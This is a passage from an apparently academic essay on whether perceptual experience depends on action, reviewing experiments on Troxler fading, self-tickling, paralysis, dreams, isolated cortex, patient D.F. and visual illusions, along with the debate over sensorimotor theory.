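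A simpler version of the model has one patch, which is either coloured or grey. Suppose the viewer is certain at first that it is coloured, and believes that at each step it has a probability *c* of switching from one state to the other. After *t* steps without new evidence, the probability that the patch is coloured is

p = ½ + ½(1 − 2c)^t

If *c* is 0.1, this probability falls to 0.90 after one step, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. If *c* is 0.01, it is still 0.91 after ten steps. People who expect the world to be more changeable should therefore see the patches fade sooner. Parr and colleagues propose comparing how long the patches take to fade for each person with separate measures of how changeable that person expects the world to be.

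The model also needs an assumption about how beliefs relate to experience. Parr and colleagues depict the viewer's experience as a blend of the possible pictures, weighted by their probabilities, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 looks like fading. But if people see whatever their brain considers most probable, the patch in the simplified example should never fade, because "coloured" remains more probable than "grey". Someone who uses the best-guess proposal to explain why a tomato looks solid can't simply switch to blending to explain Troxler fading. Whyte and colleagues leave open whether experience follows the most probable state or also reflects how precise the belief is.

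Parr and colleagues regard adaptation as compatible with their account. They accept that adapted cells send the brain little precise information, but argue that this wouldn't make a viewer stop seeing a patch they had already seen, unless they expected that it might change. This reply is reasonable if experience consists in a belief that outlasts the signal. Someone who thinks that seeing a colour depends on a continuing signal from the eye can explain why the patch disappears without assuming that the viewer expects change.

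If a device keeps a picture on exactly the same part of the retina, the picture fades even though the viewer is free to look around. On the adaptation account, it fades because the signal never changes. Parr and colleagues reply that looking around can't prevent the fading because no eye movement can bring new evidence about the picture. Both accounts can explain the fading, so it doesn't favour either.

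Troxler fading is good evidence that eye movements help keep things visible, and it concerns how things look, not just what people can do. But eye movements also change the signal from the retina. To test whether movement contributes anything more, researchers have to replay that signal to a still eye, as INTREPID does with the face. The INTREPID result may not apply to Troxler fading, however. In *Motion-induced blindness and Troxler fading*, Sagi (2014) notes that Troxler fading affects dim objects, whereas a moving pattern can also make bright ones vanish, and distinguishes the mechanisms the two effects share from those they don't.

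### Objects that respond to the hand

Flash suppression hides images from awareness more reliably. Researchers show one eye a rapidly changing pattern of coloured rectangles, and the person can then fail to notice an image shown to the other eye for several seconds. The researchers measure how long the person takes to notice it.

In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, including Seth, used this method with unfamiliar virtual objects that people turned by hand while wearing a headset. Sometimes the object followed the person's movements, and sometimes it replayed a recorded movement. It became visible sooner when it responded to the hand. The result was the same in a second experiment, where people could move the object more freely.

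The first experiment also included objects that turned the opposite way from the hand, and these broke through about as quickly as objects that turned the normal way. A sensorimotor theorist can say that a reversed link is just as lawful as a normal one. But if the effect depends on mastery acquired over years of handling things, objects that turned the familiar way should have broken through faster. The results fit better with the idea that the brain quickly detects whether an object is under the person's control.

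In *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, Lina Skora, Seth and Ryan Scott tested newly learned links between symbols and actions. Participants learned to press a key with the index finger when they saw one symbol and with the little finger when they saw another. A third symbol required no response. The researchers then hid each symbol behind the flashing pattern while the participant prepared to respond with one of the two fingers. If sensorimotor predictions affect awareness, participants should see a symbol sooner when they have prepared the finger that matches it. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, before participants reported seeing the symbols.

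| Symbol | Experiment 1 (49 people) | Experiment 2 (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the prepared finger | 6,311 | 6,516 |
| Goes with the other finger | 6,356 | 6,809 |
| Goes with no action | 6,280 | 6,691 |
| New to the participant | 6,207 | 6,340 |

In Experiment 1, matching symbols appeared only 45 milliseconds sooner than mismatched ones, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect. Skora and colleagues suspected that people had stopped thinking about the action because they used the same finger throughout a block of trials. In Experiment 2, the finger varied from trial to trial, and people reported the symbol before judging the direction of a small line drawn over it. Matching symbols then appeared 293 milliseconds sooner, and the evidence strongly favoured an effect, both in this experiment alone and when the researchers combined the two.

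That figure warrants caution, partly because each person completed only eight trials, one for each pairing of a symbol with a finger. In Experiment 2, average times for the two fingers differed by 393 milliseconds, which was well within chance on a simple test, whereas a more complex statistical model gave overwhelming evidence for the smaller difference of 293 milliseconds. The model accounts for some people being slower than others, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a replication with more trials would be more convincing. New symbols appeared soonest, perhaps because novelty attracts attention, and the theory didn't predict this.

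The experiment also trained people to respond to symbols, not to expect the symbols to change when the person moved. Skora and colleagues accept that this is simpler than a full sensorimotor contingency. They also accept that a matching symbol might speed up the finger movement after the person has seen the symbol, or make the person confident enough to respond sooner. Suzuki's comparison of live and replayed objects is closer to what sensorimotor theorists mean by a contingency, but it also relies on people's reports of what they see. Both studies support the view that action affects when people *say* that something has become visible. A change in experience is a plausible explanation, but neither study measures it directly.

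### Why it is hard to tickle oneself

Acting can also make a sensation weaker. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert asked people to move a robot with one hand while a second robot stroked their other palm with a piece of foam. When the foam copied the person's movement exactly, it tickled less than when the second robot moved by itself. Delaying the stroke by up to a fifth of a second, or turning its direction away from the hand's, made it more ticklish again.

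These results suggest that the brain uses its own commands to predict what a touch will be like and when it will happen, and then reduces the feeling of the predicted touch. People in these experiments caused the delayed strokes too, which makes it less likely that they gave the foam low tickle ratings just because they felt silly saying they had tickled themselves.

In 2003 Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues measured felt force without using ratings. A machine pressed on a person's finger, and the person then had to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with the other hand. People consistently pressed too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than it was. They were much more accurate when they controlled the machine with a joystick, which broke the usual relation between pushing and being pushed. This is better evidence of a change in felt strength, although people might also have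 relied on a sense of effort in the pressing hand.

Active inference explains the weakening differently. On this account, the brain lifts an arm by predicting the signals that a rising arm would produce. If the brain gave full weight to signals that the arm is still, it would correct its prediction and the arm would not move. It therefore has to reduce the weight, or precision, it gives those signals. Movement should then make sensations less precise in general, whereas the earlier account applies to the particular touch a person expects. The effect of the delayed foam fits the earlier account more naturally.

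Researchers still disagree about whether prediction makes touch feel weaker. In 2022 Emily Thomas and colleagues reported that action made predicted touches feel stronger, much as a matching action seemed to help Skora's participants see a symbol. In 2023 Xavier Job and Konstantina Kilteni traced this result to the comparison condition in that study, and again found that predicted touches felt weaker. The answer may differ between senses, because seeing an expected object and ignoring one's own touch are useful for different reasons.

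Frith used prediction to explain delusions of control, in which some people with schizophrenia feel that another person or force is moving their body. If the brain fails to predict the results of its own commands, a person's own movements should feel like things that happen to them. In line with this, people with such symptoms found their own touch about as ticklish as the experimenter's, and a group with schizophrenia reproduced a force applied to their finger more accurately than healthy people did.

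A failed prediction could explain why a movement doesn't feel like one's own, but it doesn't explain why the movement seems to belong to someone else, or why the person believes this. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, for example, the leg kicks without any command from the patient, but the patient doesn't conclude that a stranger has taken control of it. Active inference theorists suggest that when the brain can't reduce the precision of incoming signals, it compensates by making its predictions about movement unusually precise, and then attributes the remaining mismatch to an outside force. This may explain why the movement seems to have an outside cause, but not why that cause seems to be a particular person with intentions.

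### Is binding a measure of agency?

A sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. People rarely notice it until something goes wrong, so psychologists have looked for a way to measure it without asking about it directly. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras asked people to watch a fast-moving clock hand and press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later. People then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone.

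People judged the key press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each event happened alone, so the two seemed closer together in time. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the events seemed further apart, with the twitch judged 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later. Haggard and colleagues named the attraction between a voluntary action and its effect "intentional binding", and many researchers have since used it as a measure of agency.

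Marc Buehner argued that the two events seem closer together in time because people believe that one *causes* the other. In a 2012 experiment, the interval before an expected effect also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the button, although it shortened more when people pressed it themselves. On this view, an involuntary twitch doesn't produce binding because people don't think that it caused the tone.

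Suzuki, Seth and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in 2019 by comparing trials in which people pressed a virtual button with trials in which they saw the same press and heard the same tone without intending or making any movement. When the timing and appearance of the events matched, binding was just as strong without an intentional action. Intention may still contribute to binding in some cases, but we can't infer from binding alone that a person feels in control. To use binding as a measure of that feeling, researchers would have to show that an action produces more of it than an equally convincing cause outside the person's control.

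Binding is an indirect measure even of how time seems. People report where they remember the clock hand being, and a belief that two events belong together could affect the memory or the report. If the effect is perceptual, predictive processing offers a natural explanation, because a brain that expects causes and effects to be close together in time would use this expectation to correct uncertain estimates of when they happened.

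### Hills, tools and heavy backpacks

Some psychologists have claimed that a person's ability to act also changes how steep or distant things look. In experiments by Dennis Proffitt, Jessica Witt and their colleagues, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper and distances to be longer. People holding a stick judged objects just out of reach to be nearer, but only if they meant to use the stick. On this view, people see distances partly in terms of the effort or reach they would need. This resembles the idea that people experience their surroundings as an action space, or a set of options.

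Critics think that these experiments changed people's answers without changing how things looked to them. Someone who is given a heavy backpack and then asked how steep a hill is can easily guess the purpose of the backpack. In 2009 Frank Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack contained equipment for measuring muscle activity. These people gave much the same estimates as people without a backpack. That same year, Adam Woods and colleagues found that effort affected distance judgements only when they asked people to take into account how far away the target *felt*, including things other than its appearance.

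Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl devised a test that doesn't depend on what people guess. Earlier research had reported that people holding a long rod across their body judged a gap to be narrower, supposedly because the rod would make it harder to walk through. In 2014 they asked people to show the width of the gap by adjusting a second gap, which they could also have walked through. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps, and the two distortions should have cancelled out. But people holding the rod still set the second gap narrower, so a change in how the gaps looked can't explain the rod's effect on their answers.

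This means that a different answer isn't enough to establish a different experience, but not that every reported effect of tools or effort is an effect on judgement. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, which reports four experiments on motivation rather than tools or effort. One measure was how people followed a target with smooth eye movements, which may reveal how they see motion without asking them. They found that motivation affected people's behaviour but not their perception.

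This criticism does little damage to the sensorimotor theory, which doesn't imply that a hill should look steeper to someone carrying a heavy bag. It matters more for accounts on which the way things look depends on what a person can do or how much effort it would take. Supporters of those accounts could look for effects that pass Firestone and Scholl's test, which would be distortions that disappear when they ought to cancel out.

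## Can experience and action come apart?

If experience consists partly in acting, people who can't move should lose some of their experience. And if acting skilfully on things is enough for experience, people should experience whatever features guide their hands. Both predictions have apparent counterexamples, including people who stay awake while a drug paralyses them completely, and a woman who could post a card through a slot although she couldn't tell which way the slot was turned.

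### Awake but unable to move

Anaesthetists often give patients a drug that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. It stops all voluntary movement, including breathing, so a machine breathes for them. In the 1940s doctors weren't sure whether such drugs also dulled the mind. To find out, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him with a purified form of curare, a South American arrow poison. They reported in 1947 that the drug hadn't impaired his thinking or memory.

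In 1993 George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett reached the same conclusion. Their volunteers answered questions promptly, noticed when the experimenter misunderstood an answer, and later remembered what had happened in the room. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa quotes these findings in a blog post, *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010). But answering a question requires some way of signalling, so the clearest cases are people who reported their experiences only after they had recovered.

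*Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes six paralyzed people. Electrical recordings showed no activity in the muscles around their eyes, and the researchers held their eyelids open with a soft probe. All six said their vision seemed normal, although one had blurred vision because of a displaced contact lens and another noticed some areas fading.

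The researchers then asked the six volunteers to try to look at people standing to their left and right. In a lit room, four of them saw whichever face they tried to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. The extra detail was probably an illusion, since one volunteer who was asked to read a sentence could make out only a few words in the middle. A fifth volunteer saw the whole room move. In darkness, with only a small point of light in front of them, four volunteers saw the light move in the direction they tried to look, and three of these could steer it well enough to draw circles and triangles.

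Trying to move a paralysed limb can also affect what a person feels. According to *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves and felt great effort when they tried to move, "as if trying to move an object of immense weight". When they tried to bend their fingers, they felt the fingers straighten slightly.

Like the cases of paralysed eyes that Helmholtz relied on, these reports are strong evidence for the causal claim. But there were only six volunteers, some of them colleagues of the researchers, and they described their experiences after waking from a sedative that can affect memory. Earlier results were less dramatic. In 1976 John Stevens and colleagues studied one fully paralysed person, who reported that in good light the scene changed place without seeming to move.

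### The argument from paralysis

Noë describes perception as "a kind of skillful activity on the part of the animal", and elsewhere compares consciousness to dancing. Aizawa replies that a paralysed person can't dance but can still think. Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, uses paralysis to challenge Noë's view that consciousness depends on the whole organism in action. One can set out the argument as follows:

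1. If perceptual experience consists in exploring one's surroundings with the body, a person who makes no exploratory movements has no perceptual experience.
2. People under complete neuromuscular block make no exploratory movements.
3. These people see, hear and feel.
4. So perceptual experience doesn't consist in exploring one's surroundings with the body.

The argument is valid, and the second and third premises are hard to deny. The drugs act on the muscles that move the skeleton and the eyes, so the heart keeps beating and the pupils can still respond to light. But these aren't ways of exploring. Aizawa also points out that Noë treated paralysis and quadriplegia as the same thing. People with quadriplegia can usually move their eyes and head, so their experience is a weaker test of the theory.

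Sensorimotor theorists can accept that experience doesn't require action, because they can deny ever having claimed that it does. Aizawa quotes O'Regan's remark that an explorer is still an explorer while resting overnight in a tent, and Noë's statement that neither he nor O'Regan thinks action is necessary for experience. Aizawa thinks Noë's writings support both a strong reading, on which perceivers must act, and a weaker one, on which they need only have sensorimotor knowledge. He accepts that Noë argues more fully for the weaker version.

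### What a paralysed person keeps

On the weaker version, a paralysed person still sees because they keep their mastery, the practical knowledge of how the scene would change if they moved. Experience then doesn't require any action at the time, but the account is still testable. If it is right, people who lose this mastery should lose the experience, or at least its usual character, even if their eyes work perfectly.

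Noë calls this "experiential blindness". His examples include people who regain their sight through surgery after many years of blindness and at first can't make sense of what they see, and people who are confused when they first put on distorting goggles. Aizawa and Fred Adams object that the problem in these cases lies in the sensory signals rather than a lack of skill. In *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010), Nivedita Gangopadhyay accepts that this objection exposes limits in Noë's theory, but argues that it doesn't refute the idea that perception and action depend on each other. These people usually describe a confusing experience rather than no experience, so their reports support the character claim more than the existence claim.

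Locked-in syndrome tests whether mastery survives years of paralysis. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves people fully conscious but able to do little more than blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking one eye, and he describes sights, sounds and bodily discomforts throughout it. When Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with the syndrome in 2011, 47 of the 65 who gave complete answers said they were happy. So long-term paralysis doesn't seem to strip experience of content or feeling. But most of these people can still move their eyes, so their cases don't show that someone can see without any exploratory movement.

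People with locked-in syndrome may have lost some of their sensorimotor mastery. In 2008, Massimiliano Conson and colleagues found that they had trouble with tasks that others solve by imagining their own hands moving, but not with comparable visual tasks. If practical knowledge of the hand fades while things look the same as before, that knowledge isn't part of what seeing them is like. A sensorimotor theorist can reasonably reply that looking depends mainly on knowledge about the eyes and head, but would have to say beforehand which knowledge matters for which experience. Researchers could then check whether people who had lost that knowledge also noticed a change in the experience.

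Another reply is that action needn't involve the muscles. Aizawa mentions Anthony Morse's suggestion that it can be mental simulation, and active inference counts a shift of attention as a covert action. Whitham's volunteers could shift their attention, but their vision seemed normal when the researchers opened their eyes for them, not just when they tried to look somewhere. A defender can say that the volunteers were already attending to something. That may well be true, but to test it researchers would need to find a person who is awake without attending to anything.

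Some theorists appeal instead to merely possible action. This makes sense for the explorer in the tent, who can get up in the morning. But for someone who has had locked-in syndrome for ten years, saying that movement is still "possible" can only mean that they would know what to expect if they recovered, so this reply becomes the claim that sensorimotor mastery survives.

Myin and Degenaar call the experiences of paralysed people, dreamers and people imagining things "derivative". They argue that all experience depends on past interaction with the world as well as on what is happening now. A person holding a bottle touches it only with the fingertips, but feels a whole bottle because they have handled bottles before. In paralysis and dreams, experience depends almost entirely on past interaction. Myin and Degenaar therefore concede that present interaction isn't necessary. Their view also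 implies that someone who had never interacted with the world wouldn't have such experiences.

Few people are suitable for testing whether experience depends on action. In 1997 Iain Gilchrist, Valerie Brown and John Findlay described a young woman, A.I., who had been unable to move her eyes since birth. She read and looked at pictures by moving her head in quick jumps separated by pauses, much as other people move their eyes. Her case shows that people can manage without eye movements, but it doesn't show whether they can have visual experience without any movement, because she had explored with her head all her life. Someone who had never moved would be a better test, but could hardly tell us what they experienced.

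Locked-in syndrome is less of a problem for theorists who consider the living body more important than movement. Miriam Kyselo and Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2013 that sensorimotor theorists can explain it only by appealing to the body's past role. On the enactive approach, paralysed people still regulate themselves, care about what happens to them and deal with other people. This fits the facts well, but it shifts the explanation from movements, which researchers can block with a drug, to self-maintenance, which they can't stop without putting the person's life at risk.

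### Still images and moving dreams

Seeing seems to require a changing signal, which the perceiver's own movements usually provide but needn't. Stabilised images, which a device keeps on the same part of the retina, fade from view. In 1959 Robert Ditchburn, Derek Fender and Stella Mayne added small artificial movements to a stabilised image and found that some of them brought it back. Whitham and colleagues similarly suggest that their paralysed volunteers' vision didn't fade much because nobody had clamped their heads, and the faces and the light in front of them moved slightly.

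Dreams raise a different problem, because dreamers can have elaborate visual experiences with their eyes shut. In rapid-eye-movement sleep, the brainstem also paralyses most of the muscles, though not those of the eyes. Noë replies that dreams lack the stability and detail of perception. For instance, when a dreamer looks away from a sign and then back at it, the words may have changed. This can happen because there is no physical sign to keep the words the same, as there is in waking life.

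On this reply, experience can occur without contact with the world, and only *stable, detailed* experience needs such contact. Researchers can test this claim with lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can carry out instructions. In 2018 Stephen LaBerge, Benjamin Baird and Philip Zimbardo asked lucid dreamers to trace a shape with a dreamed thumb and follow it with their eyes. The dreamers' eyes moved smoothly, as awake people's eyes do when they follow a real thumb. When awake people only imagined the thumb, their eyes moved in jumps.

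So at least some things in dreams are stable enough to follow as if they were there. But a moving thumb is simple and familiar, so the result doesn't show that a dreamed page of print would stay the same. Dreams could also be unstable because brain areas involved in planning and working memory are less active in this stage of sleep, rather than because the dreamer lacks contact with the world, as Noë proposes. To decide between these explanations, researchers could compare dreams with the experiences of awake people whose senses receive almost nothing.

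The content of dreams also bears on Myin and Degenaar's appeal to past interaction. In 2011 Ursula Voss and colleagues compared the dreams of people born with paraplegia, people born deaf and unable to speak, and people without disabilities. Judges couldn't tell the groups apart from the dream reports, and people often described kinds of perception they had never had while awake. If people who have never walked can dream of what walking feels like, their own past movements can't be the only source of the experience. But these people have watched others walk and have moved other parts of their bodies, and their descriptions may borrow from other people's. The study challenges a strict version of the theory, on which each experience needs its own history of practice, but not the vaguer claim that some history is necessary.

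### Islands of awareness

An alarm clock can wake a dreamer, and a paralysed person's brain still receives signals from the eyes and skin. In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne, with Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, asked whether there could be consciousness with no input or output at all. They called such cases "islands of awareness". Possible examples are a brain kept alive outside the body, a cerebral organoid (a small piece of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory), and a part of the cortex that surgeons have disconnected.

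The third kind exists in living people. To stop severe epileptic seizures, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy, in which they cut nearly all the nerve connections of the damaged half of the cortex but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious with the other half. If the isolated half had experiences of its own, neither the patient nor anyone else could find out by asking.

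*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo et al., 2025) reports scalp recordings of electrical activity in ten awake children before and after the operation. Afterwards, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, with fewer than two cycles a second. The researchers also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the signal's strength falls as its frequency rises. On this measure, the connected side resembled the cortex of awake children, while the isolated side resembled the cortex of children in deep, mostly dreamless sleep.

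This is good evidence against ordinary waking consciousness in the isolated half, but it isn't conclusive. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have very large slow waves while plainly awake. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people* (2026) reports that coordinated activity continues after the operation in the default-mode network, a set of brain areas that become active together when people rest or let their minds wander. But similar activity occurs in anaesthetised monkeys, so it doesn't show that the isolated half is conscious.

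Measures of consciousness can also be badly wrong. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues tested several of them on six people who were awake, then awake but paralysed, then paralysed and deeply sedated. Lempel-Ziv complexity, a popular measure based on how hard a signal is to compress, averaged 0.84 when they were awake and could move, 0.62 when they were awake but paralysed, and 0.55 when they were sedated. A computer program trained to tell the first state from the third classified every five-second segment of paralysed wakefulness as unaware. This seems to be because the measure partly picks up electrical activity from muscles.

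Paralysis also affected the spectral exponent at high frequencies, but it probably doesn't explain the result in the ten children, because their isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves and each child's other hemisphere gave normal waking readings. Still, the effects of paralysis mean that low complexity alone doesn't prove that a person or a piece of tissue is unconscious.

Even if we knew that the isolated cortex was unconscious, this wouldn't show that experience requires contact with the world, because the operation also cuts the cortex off from the deep structures that keep people awake. For Solms and Friston, losing those connections would be enough to explain the loss of consciousness. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep a piece of cortex active as it is during waking life without giving it any sensory signals.

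Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, argue that the principle is compatible with islands of awareness, even though it describes systems that sense and act. A system with no sensory input has no new observations to fit, but it can still lower free energy by making its model less complex. They think the brain does this in sleep, when it removes parts of its model that it doesn't need. An isolated brain might do the same.

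This is puzzling because high complexity is usually taken as a sign of consciousness. Wiese and Friston answer that a good model of a complicated world has to be complicated, and that it stays complicated for a while after the system loses contact with the world. On their view, high complexity is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness in a complex world. They also suggest looking for evidence that a system would minimise free energy if it were reconnected.

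They go further and hold that a conscious system must at least have the *potential* to interact successfully with its surroundings through its computations. They include "potential" specifically to allow for islands of awareness, which is a large concession for anyone who thinks that experience is interaction. It is also unclear how to apply this requirement. A dreamer regains contact with the world on waking, but no surgeon can reconnect a severed hemisphere, and an organoid has never had a world to interact with. If potential means only that the tissue would work properly under some imaginable conditions, the requirement excludes very little. If it means that someone could restore the connection, then whether a hemisphere is conscious today might depend on the surgical techniques available, which is hard to believe.

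### Skilled action without matching experience

In 1988 carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. She could still see colours and fine textures, but she couldn't recognise things by their shape or tell whether a line was horizontal or vertical. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her in 1991 with a slot that they could turn to different angles. She often got the angle wrong when they asked her to hold up a card to match the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card correctly as she reached out. She also opened her fingers by the right amount to pick up blocks whose widths she couldn't tell apart.

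Milner and Goodale explained this by distinguishing two pathways in the visual system. The ventral stream, which runs from the back of the brain towards the temples, lets people recognise things and supports their visual experience. The dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the head, guides movements such as reaching. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the ventral stream. Damage to the dorsal stream can cause the opposite problem, optic ataxia, in which people can describe an object's position and shape but reach for it clumsily.

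In 2012 Thomas Schenk questioned whether D.F. used vision alone to guide her grip. He used a mirror so that she saw a block in one place and reached for it in another. When there was no block where she reached, she no longer opened her fingers to suit the size she saw. Schenk concluded that she normally relied on touch to correct her grip. Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 that she still adjusted her grip to the block she saw when the one she touched was always the same size, so she couldn't have learned the size of the block she saw by touch. They argued that she needed something to touch only because grasping empty space isn't really grasping. Their experiment makes it likely that vision guided her hand, though feedback from touch may be more important than researchers first thought.

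People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often point to a light there or correctly guess which way it is moving. A man known as T.N. lost his primary visual cortex on both sides of the brain. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues filmed him walking down a cluttered corridor without a stick, avoiding obstacles he said he couldn't see.

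Some of these people may have faint experiences. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) describes eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All of them sometimes reported seeing or sensing something in the blind area. Four did so in more than a tenth of trials, with comments such as "I could sense there was movement". In some cases the person had moved their eyes to look directly at the object. Blindsight is therefore weaker evidence for action without any experience than one might think from its name. It is still good evidence that people can do more with what they see than we would expect from their reports.

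The best-known evidence from healthy people involves the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks bigger among small circles than among large ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported that the illusion affected people's judgements of a disc's size much more than it affected how wide they opened their fingers to pick it up. People seemed to adjust their grip to the disc's true size even when they misperceived it.

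Volker Franz and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair. People had judged two discs side by side, one that looked too big and one that looked too small, but had picked up only one disc at a time. When both tasks involved a single disc, the illusion affected judgment and grip about equally. Supporters of two separate systems replied that the fingers might be avoiding the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles, which would change the grip without any illusion about size.

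Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested the obstacle explanation in 2016 with 144 people in four laboratories. They repeated the earlier experiments that had seemed to support it and added new conditions. The illusion did affect grasping, and obstacle avoidance couldn't explain the effect. This removes one of the most popular arguments that grasping escapes the errors of conscious vision. It doesn't show that conscious experience controls the grip, because the brain could use a single estimate of the disc's size for both experience and grip. It also doesn't change the evidence from D.F.'s card posting.

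### Choosing an action and steering it

In 2001 Andy Clark used findings like these to argue against what he called experience-based control, the assumption that people use the details of conscious vision to steer their movements from moment to moment. He proposed that visual experience instead helps people select actions by letting them pick out a target, decide what to do with it and think about the reasons, while other processes work out the path of the hand. He compared this to someone on Earth operating a robot on a distant planet. The operator looks at a picture and chooses which rock to collect, and the robot's sensors and programs control the grip.

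Clark's proposal explains why D.F. could post a card when someone else had told her to, but would struggle to choose a tool by its shape. It also fits the minimal theory, on which a belief is conscious when it can guide the choice of a policy, not just a reflex. The results from Kopiske's laboratories don't refute the proposal, because it doesn't require the two visual streams to be completely separate. Threading a needle is a harder case, because the person seems to use what they see at every stage. Clark can say that they are making many small choices, but if every correction counts as a choice, very little counts as fine control.

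O'Regan and Noë's account is consistent with both D.F. and blindsight, because it requires cognitive access for awareness, not just skilled movement. D.F. had little or no cognitive access to the slot's angle. Noë adds that mastery is knowledge of how things would look from elsewhere, which differs from the skill of guiding a hand. Both answers fit the evidence. But on the first, cognitive access rather than mastery explains the difference between what D.F. sees and what other people see. The second makes the theory's link between perception and action less clear, because a person could know how appearances vary and still be bad at reaching for things, as people with optic ataxia are.

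Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio accused O'Regan and Noë of "sensorimotor chauvinism". Suppose a creature is just like us, except that its eyes jump slightly faster. Its sensorimotor contingencies differ from ours, so the theory seems to imply that its visual experience differs too. Clark and Toribio see no reason to believe that every such difference affects visual experience. If experience serves to select actions, two creatures with the same choices to make could have the same experiences despite small differences in how their eyes work.

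Sensorimotor theorists answer that resemblance comes in degrees. Noë accepts that a creature would need a body like ours to perceive exactly as we do, but he thinks a creature with a somewhat different body could perceive in a somewhat similar way. The theory therefore isn't chauvinistic in the sense of denying experience to everyone unlike us, which would be its most objectionable implication, but the disagreement about small differences remains.

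A.I., a woman who couldn't move her eyes, read well and scanned pictures by moving her head in the usual pattern of jumps and pauses. The signals this produced must have differed in many details from those that other people get by moving their eyes. Her case suggests that the broad pattern of exploration matters more than the fine detail, as Clark and Toribio would expect, but nobody can compare how things looked to her with how they look to us.

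On the other hand, researchers can change a person's eye movements slightly without the person noticing. If a target moves a little each time the eyes jump towards it, the eyes gradually come to land in a different place. In 2007 Thérèse Collins, Karine Doré-Mazars and Markus Lappe found that people then misjudged where nearby dots had flashed, in the same direction as the change in their eye movements. So even a small, unnoticed change in how the eyes move can affect where things seem to be. But location is the part of visual structure most closely tied to looking, and the brain may simply be using its own motor commands as evidence about where the dots were. To support the stronger claim that every difference in contingencies changes experience, sensorimotor theorists would need to find similar effects on features much less closely tied to eye movements, such as colour.

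## Is experience in the brain or in the exchange with the world?

Even if every small change in people's eye movements turned out to change the colours they see, the movements might only be affecting the brain, and the brain alone might produce the experience. To show that interaction is part of experience, sensorimotor theorists need an argument as well as data. Theirs runs roughly as follows:

1. What an experience is like varies systematically with how the perceiver interacts with the world.
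2. The best explanation of what the experience is like refers to this pattern of interaction.
3. Whatever the best explanation refers to is part of the experience.
4. So the pattern of interaction is part of the experience.

The first premise is more plausible for experiences of location than for experiences of colour. The apparent location of things varies with how people move, but the two men who wore colour-swapping goggles still saw the colours swapped even though they had mastered some new patterns.

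Hurley and Noë defend the second premise by appealing to what makes sense to us. They say that once we learn that things loom when we approach them and disappear behind other things, we have an "aha" reaction and understand why perceiving this way is like seeing and not like hearing. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, replies that a good neural theory can do much the same. Such a theory would explain what information a brain area carries and how a person can use it, and therefore why the person ducks and reports that a ball is coming towards them. Neither explanation tells us why seeing has its particular quality, as Hurley and Noë admit.

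Silverman offers a more exact version for colour. People's judgements of similarity place colours on a map, with red nearer to pink than to green. The sensorimotor contingencies of colours could be mapped too. If the two maps had the same asymmetrical shape, they would fit together in only one way, which would explain why the look of red goes with one set of contingencies and not another. But if every colour looked slightly darker, the distances on the map would stay the same, so the match can't explain why colours look as dark as they do. Silverman answers that experiencing a colour is just experiencing one's ability to tell it from others as the light changes. People who think colours could all look darker without affecting this ability will reject that answer. Patterns of brain activity might also form a map of the same shape, in which case the match wouldn't support locating experience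 in interaction rather than in the brain.

The third premise is the weakest. The best explanation of why a television is showing a goal refers to a football match, but the match isn't part of the television.

### The same brain state with a different cause

Ned Block, Jesse Prinz, and Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa press this last point. Adams and Aizawa argue that their opponents confuse what a process is closely connected to with what it is made of. Block argues that moving and exploring help cause the relevant brain state, but that the experience would occur however that state arose. Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches experience in content and timing, and that people can still feel pain in a limb they have lost.

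Philosophers express Block's idea by saying that the brain state "screens off" the body and the world. Suppose that smoke makes an alarm sound by closing a circuit. Pressing the test button closes the same circuit, so once we know that the circuit is closed, learning whether there is smoke tells us nothing more about whether the alarm will sound. If E is an experience, N the state of the brain, and B everything happening in the body and the world, Block's claim implies that

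P(E | N, B) = P(E | N).

Ordinary observation can't easily confirm this, because brain states normally change along with what people do and encounter. Philosophers therefore imagine a perfect duplicate of someone's brain in a vat of nutrients, with a computer supplying all the signals that the original receives from its body. If the duplicate has the same experiences without a body or a world, then body and world are only causes of experience.

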